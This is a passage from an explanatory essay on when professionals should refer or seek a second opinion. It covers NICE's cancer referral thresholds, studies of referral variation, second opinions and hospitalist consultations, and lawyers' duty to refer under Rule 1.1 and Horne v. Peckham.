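One of Nicholson and colleagues' two objections to the 3% rule itself is that it uses the average risk of everybody with a given symptom or abnormal test, which may be far from a particular patient's risk. Their example is CA125, a protein in the blood that ovarian cancer often raises. Under the old cut-off, a reading of 35 units per millilitre or more counted as abnormal, and 9% of women with such a reading have ovarian cancer. That is three times the threshold, but the average includes women with very high readings. A woman with a reading of exactly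 35 has a risk of only about 1%. Risk also rises with age. At a reading of 38, it is an estimated 0.6% for a woman of 45 and 3.1% for a woman of 70.

Pauker and Kassirer's formula requires the individual patient's risk, because it is meant to determine whether referral is worthwhile for that patient. If a rule uses the average risk instead, a test can easily meet the 3% threshold even though many of the women GPs refer have a risk well below it.

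The other objection is that one threshold covers investigations that differ widely in cost and harm. A stool test or a chest X-ray is cheap and nearly harmless, so H is small and the threshold should be low. An endoscopy costs more and carries more risk. If H for the woman with the mole were 3 instead of 1, her threshold would rise from 3% to almost 9%. B also varies, because early diagnosis helps more with some cancers than with others. Nicholson and colleagues would like NICE to set the threshold for each cancer by analysing costs and benefits. They say researchers now often design new risk models to match the 3% threshold because the national guideline uses it.

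In April 2026, NICE replaced its single CA125 cut-off with cut-offs that vary by age. Women who reach the cut-off for their age get an urgent ultrasound scan, and GPs refer them if the scan suggests cancer. The table compares the new cut-offs with the CA125 readings at which a woman's own risk of cancer reaches roughly 1% and 3%. Those readings come from the evidence review for the update, NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2026).

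| Age | New cut-off for a scan | Reading at about 1% risk | Reading at about 3% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 35 | 46 | 123 |
| 50–59 | 31 | 26 | 57 |
| 60–69 | 24 | 22 | 37 |
| 70–79 | 25 | 22 | 41 |
| 80 and over | 31 | 26 | 58 |

From the age of 50, women now qualify for a scan at an individual risk between 1% and 3%, closer to 1%. This is close to what Nicholson and colleagues recommended, which was a lower threshold for a cheap and harmless test. Women in their forties qualify at a risk below 1%. NICE kept the old cut-off for them because it still detects a fair share of cancers, although the evidence was weaker. For women under 40, GPs should not rely on CA125 alone.

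The review also describes an economic model by Wu and colleagues, which is closer to Pauker and Kassirer's approach than a consensus is. In the model, women with a risk of at least 1% get a scan and those at 3% or more get an urgent referral. For women of 50 and over, this costs £23,610 for each additional year of life in good health compared with the old cut-off, which is above NICE's lower limit for good value of £20,000. Raising the threshold for a scan to between 1.2% and 1.4% brings the cost under that limit, and at about 1.5% it falls to around £10,000, less than half the cost at 1%. The result also depends on other assumptions, including the price of a scan and how much earlier doctors would catch the cancers.

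NICE still uses the 3% figure elsewhere. Its *Update information* cites the figure for a May 2025 change to referrals for cancer of the oesophagus and stomach, and NICE used it again in April 2026 for unexplained weight loss in people aged 60 and over. NICE's *Consultation comments and responses* defends the continued use of predictive values as consistent with what NICE agreed in the previous update. In *Bowel Cancer*, an answer to Parliament in April 2026, a health minister said NICE had no current plans to update the guideline further (Ahmed, 2026).

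Prostate cancer shows how B can be small even when cancer is present. GPs use a blood test called PSA, with a cut-off that rises from 2.5 for men in their forties to 6.5 for men in their seventies. PSA rises naturally with age, and many prostate cancers grow so slowly that they never shorten a man's life. NICE decided that a low cut-off for everyone would find more cancers but lead to unnecessary biopsies and treatment. It also asks GPs to consider the man's preferences, since some men might turn down a referral to avoid invasive tests and treatment that may not help them.

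### When the specialist has no free appointments

The formula covers one patient at a time and assumes the specialist can always see one more. When a clinic is full, referring one patient makes another wait. Suppose the dermatologist has one appointment left and another patient, with a 5% risk of melanoma, also needs it. With the scores used earlier, the expected gain from seeing that patient is 0.05 × 32 − 0.95 × 1 = 0.65. The woman with the mole should get the appointment only if her risk is above 5%, because only then is her expected gain larger.

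When appointments are scarce, the threshold is the melanoma risk of the patient who would otherwise get the last one. It rises as demand grows and falls when the hospital opens another clinic, even though a missed melanoma is equally harmful in both cases. In this example, it should not fall below 3%, because below that level a referral does more harm than good even if no other patient needs the appointment.

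A fixed national threshold can't adjust this way. If GPs refer everyone above 3% and the clinic can't keep up, patients with a 40% risk wait with the rest unless somebody sorts the queue. *Variation in general practice referral rate to acute medicine services* (Lyall, Beckett and colleagues, 2022) reports that hospital doctors in most large British centres cannot screen urgent medical referrals one by one. When referrals exceed what an assessment unit can handle, treatment may suffer.

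Lyall and colleagues examined 42,424 such referrals from 88 general practices around Edinburgh between 2017 and 2020. After adjusting for patients' age and poverty, they found that the quarter of practices that referred most did so at 2.15 times the rate of the quarter that referred least. About 55% of the patients referred by the high-referring practices were admitted, compared with 63% from the low-referring ones. The high-referring practices did send more people who could have stayed at home, but the difference in admission rates is small for twice as many referrals, so many of the additional patients must have been ill enough to admit. Admission is an imperfect measure of need, though, since it also depends on who is at home to look after the patient.

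### What more referrals find

The best measurement of this trade-off comes from a Norwegian study by Blinkenberg, Hetlevik and colleagues (2023), *The impact of variation in out-of-hours doctors’ referral practices*. They linked national records of nearly 2.6 million evening, night and weekend consultations by 5,552 doctors from 2016 to 2018 to hospital admissions over the following 24 hours. They then sorted the doctors into four equal groups by how each doctor's referral rate compared with the overall rate in the same municipality.

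| Doctors' referral practice | Referrals per 1,000 consultations | Heart attacks admitted per 1,000 consultations | Referred patients who went home within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 65 | 1.25 | 10% |
| Medium-low | 94 | 1.70 | 11% |
| Medium-high | 117 | 2.05 | 13% |
| High | 149 | 2.65 | 17% |

For every 1,000 consultations, doctors in the high group made about 84 more referrals than those in the low group, and hospitals diagnosed 1.4 more heart attacks among the high group's patients. That is about 60 extra referrals for each extra heart attack diagnosed, without adjusting for differences between the groups' patients. A rough calculation from Blinkenberg and colleagues' relative risks, which are adjusted for age, sex, previous illness and time of day, gives about 70.

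Counting appendicitis, stroke and blood clots in the lung as well as heart attacks lowers the unadjusted figure to about 22 extra referrals for each extra case. By the formula, these referrals are justified if catching one case is worth more than 21 unnecessary trips to hospital. The high group also sent in many more people who went home with no disease found. Hospitals recorded unexplained chest or throat pain in its patients more than three times as often per consultation as in the low group's.

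Each step up to a group of doctors who referred more patients took about 65, 66 and then 53 extra referrals to find one more heart attack. If the doctors all ranked patients in the same order and differed only in where they stopped, that number should have risen at each step, because the most obvious cases would have been referred first. Perhaps the groups saw different patients in ways the records don't capture, or perhaps the doctors disagreed about which patients looked ill as well as about how cautious to be.

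Patients who were not referred were no more likely to die within 30 days in one group of doctors than in another, so these deaths gave no sign that any group referred too little. Among referred patients, mortality was about 10% lower in the high and medium-high groups than in the medium-low group, but one would expect that if those doctors referred healthier people.

Blinkenberg and colleagues infer that low-referring doctors probably overlooked some serious cases, but mostly mild ones. Some of those patients may also have come back and been sent to hospital later, which the study did not track. Mortality is also an insensitive measure of the harm, because one more missed heart attack per 1,000 consultations would add little to the total deaths in a month, yet it could leave a patient with lasting heart damage.

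### Caution or lack of skill

The Norwegian doctors who referred most tended to be younger and to have done fewer out-of-hours shifts. They might refer more because they tolerate uncertainty less. But less experienced doctors may also find it harder to tell a sick patient from a healthy one, and this alone can make them refer more.

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) used records of more than 4 million possible pneumonia cases to separate differences in skill from differences in caution among radiologists reading chest X-rays. If radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often should have missed fewer cases. *Selection with Skills*, Chan's early summary of the work, instead reports that radiologists who diagnosed more cases also missed more among the patients they cleared.

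A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose each of two radiologists reads 1,000 X-rays, of which 50 show pneumonia.

| | Diagnoses | Correct | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More skilled | 80 | 45 | 35 | 5 |
| Less skilled | 150 | 40 | 110 | 10 |
| Less skilled, limited to 80 diagnoses | 80 | 33 | 47 | 17 |

A manager who saw only the number of diagnoses might conclude that the second radiologist was too cautious and tell him to diagnose only 80. He would raise fewer false alarms but miss 17 cases instead of 10. If a missed pneumonia is much worse than a false alarm, as the radiologists in the study seem to have believed, he was right to diagnose more. Chan and colleagues estimate that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in how often radiologists diagnose pneumonia. According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, skill explains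 nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases.

The formula gives a level of risk, so two radiologists who agree on the benefit and harm should use the same threshold, even if one is more skilled. A faint shadow may leave the skilled radiologist with a 1% suspicion of pneumonia and the less skilled one with 8%, because he can't rule it out. With a shared threshold of 5%, only the less skilled radiologist would diagnose pneumonia, though both would be following the same rule. But if a hospital imposes the same referral rate on everyone, or tells everyone to ignore shadows below a certain size, it prevents the less skilled radiologist from allowing for his greater uncertainty.

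However, less skill doesn't always lead to more referrals. Suppose a family doctor knows that 2% of worrying moles are melanomas but can't tell which ones are more likely to be. He should refer every patient with a worrying mole if his threshold is 1%, and none of them if it is 3%.

A shared risk threshold works only if doctors know how uncertain they ought to be, and research on confidence suggests that many don't. Chan and colleagues conclude that improving radiologists' skill would do more good than uniform guidelines on when to diagnose. Their estimates cover a single disease and rest on a model of how radiologists decide, so the balance could differ for family doctors, who see every kind of complaint. Similarly, Blinkenberg and colleagues would accept higher referral rates from less experienced out-of-hours doctors, and would rather help doctors make better decisions than press all of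 them to refer less.

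## How often do second opinions change a diagnosis or treatment, and are patients better off?

Second opinions often differ from first ones, but few studies have checked which doctor was right or whether the patient did better afterwards.

A much-quoted figure comes from *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017), by James Naessens and colleagues. They examined the records of 286 patients whom primary care had referred to general internists at the Mayo Clinic, a large referral hospital in Minnesota, in 2009 and 2010, and compared each referral diagnosis with the clinic's final one. The two matched for 36 patients (12%). The clinic refined the original diagnosis for 188 patients (66%) and reached a "distinctly different" one for 62 (21%).

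These cases were closer to referrals than to second opinions, because primary care doctors often refer such patients before settling on a diagnosis. A family doctor who writes "abdominal pain" in the referral letter hasn't made a mistake if the internist later finds gallstones. The Mayo Clinic announced that as many as 88% of such patients go home with a new or refined diagnosis that changes their care plan. But the study measured diagnoses and costs, not care plans, and most of the 88% received a refined diagnosis rather than a new one.

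In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *20 percent of patients with serious conditions are first misdiagnosed, study says*, Naessens warned against applying the 21% to ordinary visits: "It's not going to be 20 percent wrong every time". These patients reached the clinic because their conditions were serious enough for someone to want another look. This is a selection effect, since the cases studied are not typical of all cases.

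The newspaper cites an estimate that doctors misdiagnose about 5% of American adults who seek outpatient care each year. Suppose family doctors see 1,000 patients and misdiagnose 50. They refer 100 patients, of whom 21 have a wrong diagnosis, the same rate as at the Mayo Clinic. The other 29 misdiagnosed patients are among the 900 who aren't referred, a rate of about 3%. The doctors choose whom to refer fairly well, since a patient they refer is more than six times as likely to have a wrong diagnosis as one they keep. Yet more than half of the misdiagnosed patients never reach a specialist. Naessens also worried about these patients, whom no study of referrals can count.

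### Five estimates of the change rate

Lipitz‐Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, used a much stricter definition of change. They reviewed 120 patients who came to Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York in 2018 with a new or suspected cancer and a treatment plan from a doctor elsewhere. For each type of cancer, two of the centre's specialists read the records. The specialists counted a change only if they expected it to affect the patient's prognosis or morbidity (illness and complications caused by the disease and its treatment). They did not count swapping one chemotherapy for another that should work equally well. They also did not count finding that a tumour had spread further than the first doctor thought, unless that finding altered the treatment.

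Burger and colleagues studied patients who came to a university hospital in Utrecht for a second opinion in general internal medicine, most often about fatigue or abdominal pain. Greenfield and colleagues reviewed studies of second opinions that patients sought themselves. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) is a similar but non-systematic review for cancer.

| Source | Patients | What counted as a change | Result |
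|---|---|---|---|
| *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* | 286 people whom primary care sent to the Mayo Clinic | A final diagnosis distinctly different from the referral diagnosis, with refinements counted separately | 21% different, 66% refined |
| Lipitz‐Snyderman and colleagues | 120 people with new or suspected bowel, lung, head and neck, or bone marrow cancer | A change of treatment that should affect prognosis or morbidity | 35% better; 2% worse, including one harmed by delay |
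| Burger and colleagues | 173 people, 85% of whom had no diagnosis | A definite diagnosis that the patient did not have before; any new or altered treatment | 13% new diagnosis, 56% new treatment |
| Greenfield and colleagues | 33 studies in many specialties, 17 of which compared the two opinions | Varied by study | Diagnosis changed in 13–15% in some general programmes; diagnosis and treatment both changed in 11–56% |
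| Jahanzeb | 60 publications on people with cancer | Varied by study | Opinions differed in 5–69% |

The figures vary so widely that an average would mean little. A hospital could cite a real study when advertising the highest figure, and an insurer could cite another when quoting the lowest.

### Why the rates differ so much

The rates vary partly because of who seeks a second opinion and for what condition. In a national American programme that Jahanzeb cites, the second doctors changed the diagnosis of 14.8% of all 6,791 patients, but of only 5.1% of the 588 with cancer or blood disease. They changed treatment for 37.4% of all patients and 27.0% of those with cancer or blood disease. A biopsy usually supports a cancer diagnosis, so a second doctor is less likely to overturn it. Many cancer patients also seek a second opinion for confirmation or reassurance (between 49% and 81% in the surveys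 that Jahanzeb reviewed). By contrast, Greenfield and colleagues report that 59% of patients who sought a second opinion at one neurological clinic hoped for a different diagnosis or treatment.

Difficult cases don't always raise the change rate. Most of the Utrecht patients had symptoms that several doctors might fail to explain. The internists there found a diagnosis for only 21 of the 147 who arrived without one (14%) and replaced the diagnosis for two of the 26 who had one (8%). Burger and colleagues note that the first and second doctors in the Dutch system have similar expertise and equipment, which may also have kept the rate down.

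A large gap in expertise can raise the rate of changed diagnoses. In *Diagnostic Differences in Expert Second-Opinion Consultation Cases at a Tertiary Sarcoma Center*, pathologists who specialise in rare soft-tissue tumours changed the diagnosis in 38% of the 581 cases they received in 2012. *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management* (Lysack, Hoy and colleagues, 2013) cites two comparisons. In general radiology practice, where most scans are normal, two radiologists disagree about 3% of the time. Among university specialists in brain and neck imaging, the rate was 2%, even though 92% of their scans showed disease. Abnormal scans therefore needn't produce much disagreement when both readers have the same training.

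Who requests the second opinion might also matter, since doctors should be better than patients at suspecting errors, but the evidence is mixed. Jahanzeb cites a study of 684 men with prostate biopsies in which the second pathologist changed the diagnosis in 41.4% of cases when a urologist had asked and 25.0% when the patient had. But in *Impact of Second Opinions in Breast Cancer Diagnostics and Treatment*, a study of women in the Netherlands, the two opinions differed in 42.5% of cases when a doctor had asked and 45.6% when the patient had, a gap well within chance.

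The reported rate of change can depend as much on how a study defines a change as on which patients it includes. In *Relevance of minor discrepancies at second pathology review in gynaecological cancer*, expert pathologists re-examined samples from 259 women. They disagreed with the original report in 33.5% of cases, but the disagreement was major in only 6.9%. The breast cancer study found some difference for 45.3% of 470 untreated patients and a major one for 29.1%. *Virtual Second-Opinion Delivery for Oncology Patients* (Shah, Shi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an online programme at Stanford. According to Cancer Today, doctors in the programme recommended at least a minor change for more than half of 657 people with cancer. The Utrecht figure of 56% for new treatment also uses a broad definition, since more than a quarter of those treatments included vitamin or iron supplements.

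Even a single study can yield very different percentages. Dutch researchers compared first and second opinions for 188 people with lung cancer, found 91 disagreements, and judged that 53 of these could have a major effect on survival, illness or quality of life. Greenfield and colleagues report a major potential effect in up to 58% of cases, but 58% is the share of disagreements (53 of 91). The share of patients is 28%, which is the figure Jahanzeb gives and the one a patient needs when deciding whether to seek a second opinion.

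Some second opinions differ because the second doctor knows more about the case. In Utrecht, a median of 97 days passed between the last visit to the previous doctor and the first visit for the second opinion. In that time, an illness can become easier to recognize or go away. The Utrecht internists also ordered new tests and repeated old ones. About three in ten of the repeated CT scans showed something relevant, although only about ten patients had a repeat scan. A first doctor who reasoned perfectly from the information available at the time may therefore look mistaken later.

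At the New York cancer centre, new information was less important. Nine of the 13 diagnostic changes that affected treatment came from rereading scans and test results that the patient had brought. Most of the others depended on a new biopsy. Rereading old evidence tests the first doctor's judgement, while a new biopsy tests whether that doctor had enough evidence.

Judgement seems to explain much of the disagreement about bones and joints. *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany* (Weyerstraß, Prediger and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,414 second opinions, mostly about knees, spines, hips and shoulders. The specialists worked only from documents and scans, without meeting the patients. They did not confirm 65% of the treatment recommendations, including about 82% for shoulders and 74% for knees. A disagreement counted only if it was about the general type of treatment,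 such as physiotherapy instead of surgery. However, the first doctor had usually examined the patient, so it is unsafe to assume that the specialist giving the second opinion knew better.

Diagnoses of back and neck pain vary almost as much. In *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, a surgeon and a rehabilitation doctor jointly reassessed 485 patients and agreed with the original surgeon's diagnosis in 53% of cases. Of 99 people first diagnosed with a trapped nerve in the neck, 41 received a new diagnosis unrelated to the spine, most often muscle pain.

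Most doctors who give a second opinion know what the first doctor concluded, which probably makes them less likely to change it. *Are Second-Opinions Objective?* describes an experiment in which 172 orthopaedic surgeons and 160 neurologists in Israel chose treatments for written cases with no clearly best option. In some of the cases, the researchers told them that another doctor had already given an opinion. According to Weyerstraß and colleagues' summary of such research, surgeons who know that another doctor recommended intervening are more likely to recommend it themselves. In another survey, about two-thirds of 65 oncologists thought such influence was likely.

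Second doctors may also keep some disagreements to themselves. In interviews that Jahanzeb cites, Dutch cancer specialists said they avoided mentioning minor differences because they didn't want to damage their relationship with the referring doctor. A patient may therefore hear that two doctors agree when the second would have done something slightly different.

### Was the second opinion right?

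A change of diagnosis shows only that two doctors disagreed. To find out who was right, researchers have to compare both opinions with something else, such as other experts' judgement, a treatment guideline, or tissue a surgeon later removes.

Expert reviewers in the study by Lipitz‐Snyderman and colleagues thought that the second opinion left 42 of the 120 patients better off and two worse off. The centre had recommended what the reviewers considered an inferior chemotherapy for one of these two. The other patient's tumour bled during the wait for the second opinion, which led to a transfusion.

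In 29 of the 42 favourable cases, the centre agreed with the diagnosis and changed only the treatment. It tended to recommend less treatment, cutting back or cancelling surgery for 21 patients and adding or extending it for six. It moved nine patients from treatment to observation. The reviewers expected all 42 to suffer fewer complications or less illness in the short or long term, but only 11 to have a better prognosis. They thought only five of the first opinions departed from guidelines in an unhelpful or harmful way.

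The obvious weakness of the 42-to-two score is that the reviewers worked at the hospital whose advice they were assessing. The researchers tried to limit this bias by excluding any patient whose second opinion a reviewer had led, and by replacing a four-point scale of change with a strict yes or no. The two reviewers for each cancer agreed almost perfectly, but Lipitz‐Snyderman and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect habits shared within the hospital. The reviewers also judged what would probably happen to a typical patient and did not check what happened to the actual patients.

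Other specialists may push treatment in the opposite direction. Jahanzeb describes a survey of 238 men with prostate cancer and their urologists, in which recommendations for surgery rose from 71% at the first opinion to 91% at the second, even for low-risk disease. Men who already wanted an operation may have been more likely to consult a second surgeon. But many prostate cancers grow slowly, so the changes were probably not all improvements.

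First and second opinions can both be compared with guidelines, which neither doctor controls. Jahanzeb also cites a German study of 164 people with breast or gynaecological cancer, in which 34.8% of the first opinions did not comply with guidelines. The researchers judged that the second opinions improved care for 56.7% of patients, so they must have counted some changes to advice that already complied as improvements. Following a guideline makes good treatment more likely, but it doesn't show that a particular patient benefited.

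Surgical pathology gives the most direct check on a second opinion. At the Calgary hospital where Lysack and colleagues work, a specialist radiologist rereads every outside scan of a head or neck cancer before the team discusses the case, so these second opinions were routine rather than prompted by a patient's or doctor's doubt. The rereading changed the stage assigned to the cancer (how far it has grown and spread) in 56% of 94 cases, usually to a more advanced one. Thirty of the patients then had surgery, and a pathologist examined the tissue removed.

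| Compared with the pathologist's finding in 30 patients | First report correct | Second report correct |
|---|---|---|
| Overall stage | 40% | 93% |
| Size and extent of the main tumour | 43% | 93% |
| Spread to lymph nodes in the neck | 57% | 70% |

Of the 17 changes of stage in this group, 16 were correct. That is strong evidence for the specialist, but the first reports were often incomplete rather than wrong. Fourteen of the 30 did not give enough detail to classify the main tumour. The specialist also had the first report and sometimes extra clinical information, so the two readers were not working from the same evidence.

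Comparing overall stages also misses some mistakes. For a 70-year-old man with cancer of the larynx, the first report was exactly right, but the specialist added cancer in lymph nodes on both sides of the neck, where the pathologist found none. Both reports count as correct in the comparison because his main tumour was already large enough for stage IV. Nobody could check either report against a pathologist's findings for the 64 patients who did not have surgery. The 30 who did were not a random sample, because surgery depended partly on what the scans appeared to show.

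Two other studies had results similar to Calgary's. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* includes a study of 71 prostate scans in which specialists disagreed with the first report in 30% of cases and were right in most of them. Jahanzeb cites another study, of 147 people without a breast cancer diagnosis who sent their breast images to specialists for a second opinion. The first reader had not detected 35% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed after the specialists' review. This is good evidence that the second opinions found real disease, but it doesn't show how many people had a biopsy that found no cancer.

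These results mostly come from specialists rereading images that generalists had already read. They support asking someone who is better at the task, but provide little evidence on whether it helps to ask an equal.

### How patients fared afterwards

A second opinion can be correct without leaving the patient better off. Burger and colleagues checked the Utrecht patients' records for changes in their main complaint. It improved or disappeared in 49 of the 173 patients (28%), stayed the same in 56 and got worse in nine. The records did not include an outcome for the other 59, about a third of the patients.

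Patients who received a new treatment improved more often than those who did not (34% against 21%), though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Part of the difference is due to missing outcomes, because doctors lost track of 45% of the untreated patients and 26% of the treated ones. Among patients whose outcome is known, 46% of the treated and 38% of the untreated improved.

A new diagnosis seems to have mattered more. Of the 23 patients who received one, 12 improved, 4 did not, and the outcome for the other 7 is unknown. The most common new diagnosis was a trapped nerve in the abdominal wall, which doctors often miss and the Utrecht internists knew to look for. But conditions that doctors can recognise may also be easier to treat than those they can't.

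Of the patients who got neither a new diagnosis nor a new treatment, 22% improved anyway. People tend to look for another doctor when they feel at their worst, and many would have recovered somewhat without one. Reassurance may have helped too. The study had no comparison group of similar patients who got no second opinion, so it can't separate these effects.

The German orthopaedic programme allowed a rough comparison, because about 40% of the patients who reported their choice did not follow the second opinion. Weyerstraß and colleagues found no difference in satisfaction with the result between those who followed it and those who chose another treatment. Three months after the second opinion, about 60% of the 369 patients who answered felt better and 12% felt worse. The similar satisfaction is weak evidence of whether the second doctors were usually right, because patients chose for themselves,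 and someone whose knee was already improving might well have ignored a recommendation to operate. A question about satisfaction could also miss a real difference in pain or movement.

Patients like second opinions. In one national programme that Greenfield and colleagues reviewed, 95% were satisfied, and among Israelis who had sought a second opinion, 91% preferred it to the first. Many said the second doctor listened more or explained things better. Those are real benefits, but a patient can't easily tell from a good conversation whether the advice is correct. The benefits also may not last, since satisfaction at a neurological clinic had fallen back to its earlier level within two years.

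None of the 33 studies in that review had a control group, hid from the people assessing the results which patients had received a second opinion, or looked for unintended consequences such as delay. None measured whether second opinions that patients sought themselves were worth their cost. *Second opinions for spinal surgery* also found signs that second opinions reduce back surgery and spending, but only in weak studies. Hardeep Singh, who helped run both the experiment on doctors' confidence and the study of the American programme, told Healthcare Dive that "what we don't know is the outcomes".

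Based on the current figures, second opinions from specialists often correct or improve on the first, particularly for cancer and for scans that a generalist has read. But nobody knows how many patients live longer or feel better as a result. A convincing study would randomly choose who gets a second opinion straight away among people who want one, but this hasn't been done yet.

### Do patients do better when their doctor consults more?

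The Chicago hospital study of consultations similarly had no data on patient outcomes. *Association of Variation in Consultant Use Among Hospitalist Physicians* (Stevens, Hatfield and colleagues, 2020) had outcome data for 711,654 hospital admissions of Americans aged 66 and over in 2014.

Because sicker patients get more consultations, comparing patients who had many with patients who had few would be useless, so Stevens and colleagues compared doctors instead. Patients at a large hospital usually get whichever hospitalist is on duty, so the assignment is close to random. The researchers used 2013 admissions to measure how often each hospitalist consulted specialists, adjusting for the patients' diagnoses and usual practice at the hospital. They labelled the top quarter "high-consulting" and then tracked outcomes for all the hospitalists' patients in 2014.

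| Outcome in 2014 | High-consulting hospitalists | Other hospitalists |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations per admission | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Average stay | 6.1 days | 5.8 days |
| Medicare charges on top of the hospital's fixed fee | $1,427 | $1,265 |
| Patients discharged to their own home | 41.5% | 42.9% |
| Patients who saw a specialist within 90 days | 66.5% | 64.9% |
| Patients readmitted within 30 days | 17.5% | 17.0% |
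| Patients who died within 30 days | 10.3% | 10.3% |

Adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals removed the gap in readmissions, but the high-consulting group's charges were still about $138 higher per admission and its stays were still 4% longer. Stevens and colleagues conclude that at least some of the additional consultations were unnecessary and that hospitals could save money by reducing them.

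The study is better than most evidence on second opinions because the patients and doctors did not choose each other. It still has several limits. Doctors in the group that consulted less still asked for advice about once per patient, and the other group averaged only 0.3 more consultations per admission. The study therefore tests the value of a few additional consultations, not of consultation in general.

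An effect on deaths could also have been too small for the study to detect. The adjusted odds of death were 1% higher in the high-consulting group, with a margin of error from 2% lower to 3% higher. At a death rate of 10.3%, this range runs from about two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients to about three more. The 300 or so additional consultations per 1,000 patients could therefore have prevented two deaths, or one for roughly every 150 consultations, which many people would consider well worth the money.

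Deaths within a month may be a poor measure of a hospitalist's work anyway. Goodwin, Lin and colleagues (2012), in *Variation in Length of Stay and Outcomes among Hospitalized Patients*, studied 131,710 patients in Texas and found that hospitalists differed considerably in how long they kept patients and where they sent them afterwards, but very little in how many of their patients died or came back. If the choice of hospitalist hardly affects mortality, a hospitalist's habit of consulting probably doesn't either. A specialist who spares a patient a wrong drug or a needless procedure might do a lot of good that neither study would detect, and Stevens and colleagues had no data on symptoms or satisfaction.

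Another limit is that near-random assignment makes the patients comparable but not the doctors. A hospitalist who is slow to discharge patients gives more specialists time to see them, so the longer stays may partly reflect slow discharging rather than the consultations. Stevens and colleagues also suggest that some high-consulting hospitalists were filling gaps in their knowledge or passing on work when they had too many patients. In *Factors Associated With Inpatient Subspecialty Consultation Patterns Among Pediatric Hospitalists*, a study of 7,283 children in hospital, doctors in their first two years as senior physicians were more likely to consult than experienced ones.

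If less knowledgeable doctors consult more and their patients die no more often than other doctors' patients, the consultations may be the reason. A hospital that reduced consultations could then harm patients, even though consulting appears to have no benefit in the comparison. The same problem arose with the radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia because they were less sure of what they saw.

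Comparisons that vary the available advice but keep the same hospitalist would avoid this problem. Stevens and colleagues cite a study that comes close, in which patients admitted with heart conditions did at least as well when senior cardiologists were away at major conferences as at other times. But they also cite a study in which patients were less likely to die in hospital, and improved sooner, if their doctors followed infectious disease specialists' recommendations. Doctors may find advice easier to follow when a patient is already doing well, so that result may overstate the benefit. Still, it suggests that the value of a consultation depends on the specialty and on what the doctor does with the advice, differences that an average over 711,654 admissions doesn't show.

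## When must a lawyer consult another lawyer?

A lawyer in the United States who isn't competent to handle a matter must become competent, bring in someone who is, or decline the work. This duty comes from the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.1*, a model that each state can adopt or alter. The rule requires "the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the representation", and Kansas Courts' *Rule 240 1.1* uses the same words.

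The official comments, as given by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, list factors that count towards competence, including how complex and specialised the matter is, the lawyer's experience and training, how much time she can spend studying the matter, and whether she could feasibly refer it to an established specialist or consult one. A lawyer who could easily have phoned a specialist therefore has less excuse for a poor job than one who couldn't. In an emergency, when asking anyone is impractical, a lawyer may help with a matter outside her competence, but only as far as the emergency requires.

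The bakery's lawyer can keep the trademark claim if she learns the law it requires, since under the comments a beginner can be as competent as a veteran. If she doesn't learn it, she may handle the claim only with another lawyer's help.

The rule applies to any lawyer who lacks competence, however confident she feels. A trademark lawyer who thinks a case could go either way has no duty to consult anyone, because she can be competent and still be unsure of the result. But a lawyer who has misunderstood trademark law breaks the rule even if she feels certain. An earlier version made this explicit. It barred lawyers from handling alone any matter that they knew "or should know" they were not competent to handle, according to *Legal Malpractice* (Feyerherm, 1981).

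In principle, the competence rule covers a lawyer who is wrong but confident. But nobody checks her competence before she starts, so she has to apply the rule to herself. If she doesn't know what she is missing, she can't tell from the rule that she needs help. Disciplinary bodies and courts can apply it only afterwards, usually once a client has complained.

### The duty to refer

The client's main remedy is to sue for malpractice. In *Horne v. Peckham* (1979), a California appeals court held for the first time that a lawyer in general practice can be negligent for failing to refer a client to a specialist.

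According to Feyerherm, Roy Horne asked his lawyer, Jordan Peckham, in 1967 to set up a "Clifford trust". A family could lower its tax by placing property that earned income in such a trust for at least ten years, so that a child or parent in a lower tax bracket owed the tax on that income. Horne first meant to use a patent with ten years left to run, and later asked whether a five-year licence of the patent would work instead.

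Peckham told Horne that he had no expertise in tax, but could draft the documents if somebody else worked out what they should contain. He spoke briefly to a lawyer whom the Hornes' accountant had recommended as an expert in profit-sharing plans. Peckham testified that this lawyer approved the licence, but the lawyer disputed that they had discussed it. Peckham also read a couple of pages from the accountant and a legal encyclopedia. In 1970 the tax authorities audited the Hornes and decided that the trust didn't work. A jury awarded the couple about $65,000.

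The appeal court approved the trial judge's jury instructions, which came from medical malpractice cases. Under them, a lawyer in general practice must refer the client to a specialist, or recommend a specialist's help, if a reasonably careful and skilful practitioner would do so in the same circumstances. A lawyer who goes ahead without a specialist must show the knowledge, skill and care of one. The court added that general practitioners can handle many tax matters well.

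If a careful generalist would have referred the bakery's trademark claim but the owner's lawyer keeps it, the court will compare her work with a trademark specialist's. If her work is that good, her failure to refer has probably caused the owner no loss, and he has to prove a loss to win. The threshold for referral depends on what a careful colleague would have done, whereas England's cancer guideline sets it at a risk above 3%.

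Peckham knew that he lacked the necessary expertise, said so, and consulted a supposed tax expert. But he didn't know that the expert had practised law for less than a year, and the two men later disagreed about what he had asked. The court never decided whether this consultation met the duty, because Peckham argued only that he had no duty to refer.

Feyerherm criticises the court for borrowing a medical rule without asking whether the professions are alike. A family doctor in 1967 could look up a certified specialist in a directory. California didn't certify legal specialists until 1973, and by June 1980 only ten states ran such programmes. A lawyer who wanted a tax expert had to rely mostly on reputation, which is roughly what Peckham did. The objection is good because a duty to refer helps the client only if the lawyer can tell who is better. But it doesn't excuse Peckham, because he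 could at least have asked about the man's experience.

Clients may also struggle to prove that a lawyer fell short of a specialist's standard. In *Wright v. Williams*, a California Court of Appeal case, three men sued a lawyer over specialised work he had done for them. They lost because they called no expert to testify about what a prudent specialist would have done. In effect, they needed a second lawyer's opinion of the first lawyer's work, though by then it could only have helped them recover money.

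### Do lawyers know when they are likely to be wrong?

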